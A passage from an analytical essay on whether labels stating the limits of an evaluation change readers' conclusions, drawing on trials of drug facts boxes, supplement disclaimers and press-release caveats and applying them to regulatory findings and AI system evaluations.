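| The explanation and advice | 71% | 53% |

A sentence or two therefore changed the choices of roughly one person in eight in the first experiment and one in five in the second. The advice made no further difference to these choices. A quarter of the trial's participants mistakenly believed that FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and more than a third thought it approves only "extremely effective" ones.

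These results probably overstate what a label would achieve outside a survey. Participants were making hypothetical choices, with the explanation in front of them and no other task. Almost half of those who read about new drugs still did not choose the older one. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest, since they had founded and held shares in a company, Informulary.

Congress and FDA's own advisers asked the agency to consider adopting the box. According to the 2013 article, FDA replied that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a later review that Woloshin co-wrote, still argues for the box, using the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as its example. The drug's facts box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful benefit for memory, reasoning or daily functioning, which a patient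 would hardly guess from FDA's approval.

### The disclaimer on dietary supplements

The disclaimer on US dietary supplements is a less encouraging precedent. Since 1994, companies have been able to claim that a supplement supports some function of the body, such as heart health, if they add a notice beginning "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration."

*Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, describes a review of 11 studies, which found that consumers mostly failed to notice the disclaimer that FDA had not evaluated a supplement, or did not change their minds because of it. Many who saw the disclaimer still believed that FDA had evaluated the product. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, nearly half wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve the effectiveness of products such as weight-loss supplements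 before they go on sale.

Some of the experiments were small. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising*, describe one that had only 78 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. But a second experiment with 199 people also found that the disclaimer did not have its intended effect, and that it even improved opinions of the product among those who already took supplements.

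A more recent study, *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025), tested a caveat about the strength of the evidence. It randomly assigned 2,239 adults to see one of four labels for fish oil supplements, which large trials have found do not prevent heart attacks and strokes. One label carried a claim on the front that the product may reduce the risk of heart disease, and a caveat in smaller type on the back that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive". Of the people who saw it, 60.3 percent thought fish oil was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9 percent of those whose label made no health claim. The caveat did not cancel out the claim, though it may have weakened the claim's effect, which the study could not test because no label carried the same claim without the caveat.

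FDA has not treated the disclaimer's placement as important. Its rules require the disclaimer on every package panel that carries a claim needing one. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the agency wrote that it had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement" and would probably propose dropping the requirement. The label would still need one copy of the disclaimer, linked to each claim.

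Green and Armstrong go much further and argue that mandatory disclaimers do not work at all. They reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that the messages increased confusion in every one. They then ran their own experiment for a court case about a disclaimer that Florida required some dentists to print beside their qualifications. When the better-qualified dentist's advertisement carried the disclaimer, 21 percent of people recommended his less qualified competitor, compared with 13 percent without it.

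The review's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. The eight-point difference could be due to chance, because with about 100 people in each group its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −2 to 18 points. The review also mixes disclaimers with warnings about alcohol, diving and violent films. In one of its experiments, with 600 doctors and pharmacists, a disclaimer reduced wrong answers about whether two drug companies were related from 58 to 46 percent. Even fewer participants thought the companies were related after reading a notice that they were.

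A facts box may work because it contains useful numbers, and a disclaimer may fail because it only describes what an agency has not done. A shopper who learns that FDA has not evaluated a statement still does not know whether the pills work. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in many other ways, and none compared the two formats directly. If it is right, NHTSA's closing sentence, which denied that the agency had cleared the cars of defects, had the same weakness as the supplement disclaimer. A number such as "5,714 of 43,781 cars" would have been more useful to a reader.

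### Caveats in press releases

Most people would never see a scope label. They would read a news story by someone who had seen the label or a press release about it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether limits stated in press releases also appear in news stories. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases on health research shortly before publication. The researchers randomly chose which ones to try to improve, and examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

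The researchers tested two changes to press releases. The first matched the main claim to the evidence, so that if a study had found only a correlation, the wording would be "may increase" rather than "increases". The second added a statement of what the study could show about cause and effect. Press offices could refuse the changes. Of the 159 press releases meant to have the added statement, 48 already included one, press offices accepted it in 66, and they rejected it in 45.

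| Outcome in the news | By random group: change proposed or not | By final press release: change present or not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Story included a statement about cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and 0% |

The middle column is the fairer test because the press releases were assigned to groups at random. It shows a small improvement in headlines and no clear effect on statements about cause, but many press releases in the comparison group were already cautious, which made any effect hard to detect. The last column, which compares what journalists actually received, shows much larger differences. However, careful press officers may also have had other habits that led to careful news.

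Cautious press releases attracted about as much coverage as others, so press offices and regulators have little to lose by stating the limits of the evidence.

Only a fifth of the news stories kept a statement about cause, even when the press release contained one. If later writers who relied on those stories dropped it at the same rate, about 4 percent of their articles would still include it. The stories seem to have preserved the wording of the main claim more reliably, so the most important limit should probably go into the sentence that people will quote. In the sentence that Musk tweeted, NHTSA could have written that airbag deployments per million miles fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, "whether or not drivers were using it". Anyone who copied the whole sentence would then have copied the limit too, although the figure would still have been wrong.

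### Who would use a scope label?

All of these trials involved consumers or journalists. Nobody has tested a label on an official deciding whether to recognise another country's approval, or on a hospital manager choosing an AI model. These readers have more reason and more time to study a label. Traficom examined the Dutch approval of Tesla's system in detail because it had to make its own decision, and a list of what RDW had not tested would have saved it some work. A label might therefore be worthwhile even if the public ignored it.

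Researchers could easily test whether readers heed a label by giving officials or journalists the same finding with or without one and asking them which claims it supports. They would need about 245 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 59 to 71 percent, the size of the effect in the cholesterol experiment.

A label can also protect its author more than its reader. According to MM+M, many consumers dismissed the supplement disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". They had a point, since a company can print the notice and still make the claim above it. An agency may also be tempted to use a label to protect itself, and a standard disclaimer such as NHTSA's contains nothing about the particular investigation. Specific entries protect the author less, because an evaluator who writes "not tested at night" has admitted something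 that readers can check and complain about.

Listing too many limits could make readers miss the finding. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong cite, 676 people watched television advertisements for two invented drugs. Those who saw versions with specific risk disclosures learned much less about the drugs' benefits. That can be harmful too, for example if a patient who needs a blood thinner remembers only the risk of bleeding. Answering STREAM's questions in full for every test in a system card would take many pages, which suits a specialist but not a buyer. The scope label should therefore fit on one page, with the details in a separate document. The evaluator should list only the untested conditions most likely to change a reader's decision.

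### Corrections, open data and penalties

A label cannot warn readers about an error that its author has not noticed. If NHTSA had attached a label in 2017 that gave only its two crash rates, readers still would not have known about the missing miles until outsiders obtained the data. Open data is therefore the better remedy when an analysis is flawed, while a label helps more when people apply a sound analysis to the wrong question.

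Companies will often object to publishing their data, and some AI test results could help an attacker. Under STREAM's compromise, an independent body sees the details and publishes a statement. This would protect secrets but leave the public relying on that body's judgement. Publishing the counts behind a result would at least let outsiders check the arithmetic.

An agency that corrects a misuse in public can respond to the exact claim a company has made, which it could not have predicted when it wrote the label. It needs to do so quickly. NHTSA clarified the 40 percent figure only after the claim had spread. An agency could watch for uses of its findings and respond within days, at little cost.

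Corrections are also easy to misread. Green and Armstrong describe a study of corrective messages that FTC lawyers had proposed for two painkillers. The 451 participants chose from lists of possible interpretations, and only 24 percent of their choices were right. In other experiments, people who had seen a correction to one advertisement became less receptive to later advertisements, including those from an unrelated company with a similar product. A correction should therefore be brief, name the claim it concerns, and state what the evidence does show.

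Legal penalties give companies a stronger reason to be careful, but they are slow. The FTC sued Evolv more than two and a half years after the company's blog post about the stadium test. Penalties also do not apply to a journalist or a foreign official who misunderstands a finding in good faith. Labels could make it easier to show that a claim was misleading. If a developer's own label said that its test did not support the claim "safe for general use", the developer would find it hard to defend an advertisement that cited the test for that claim.
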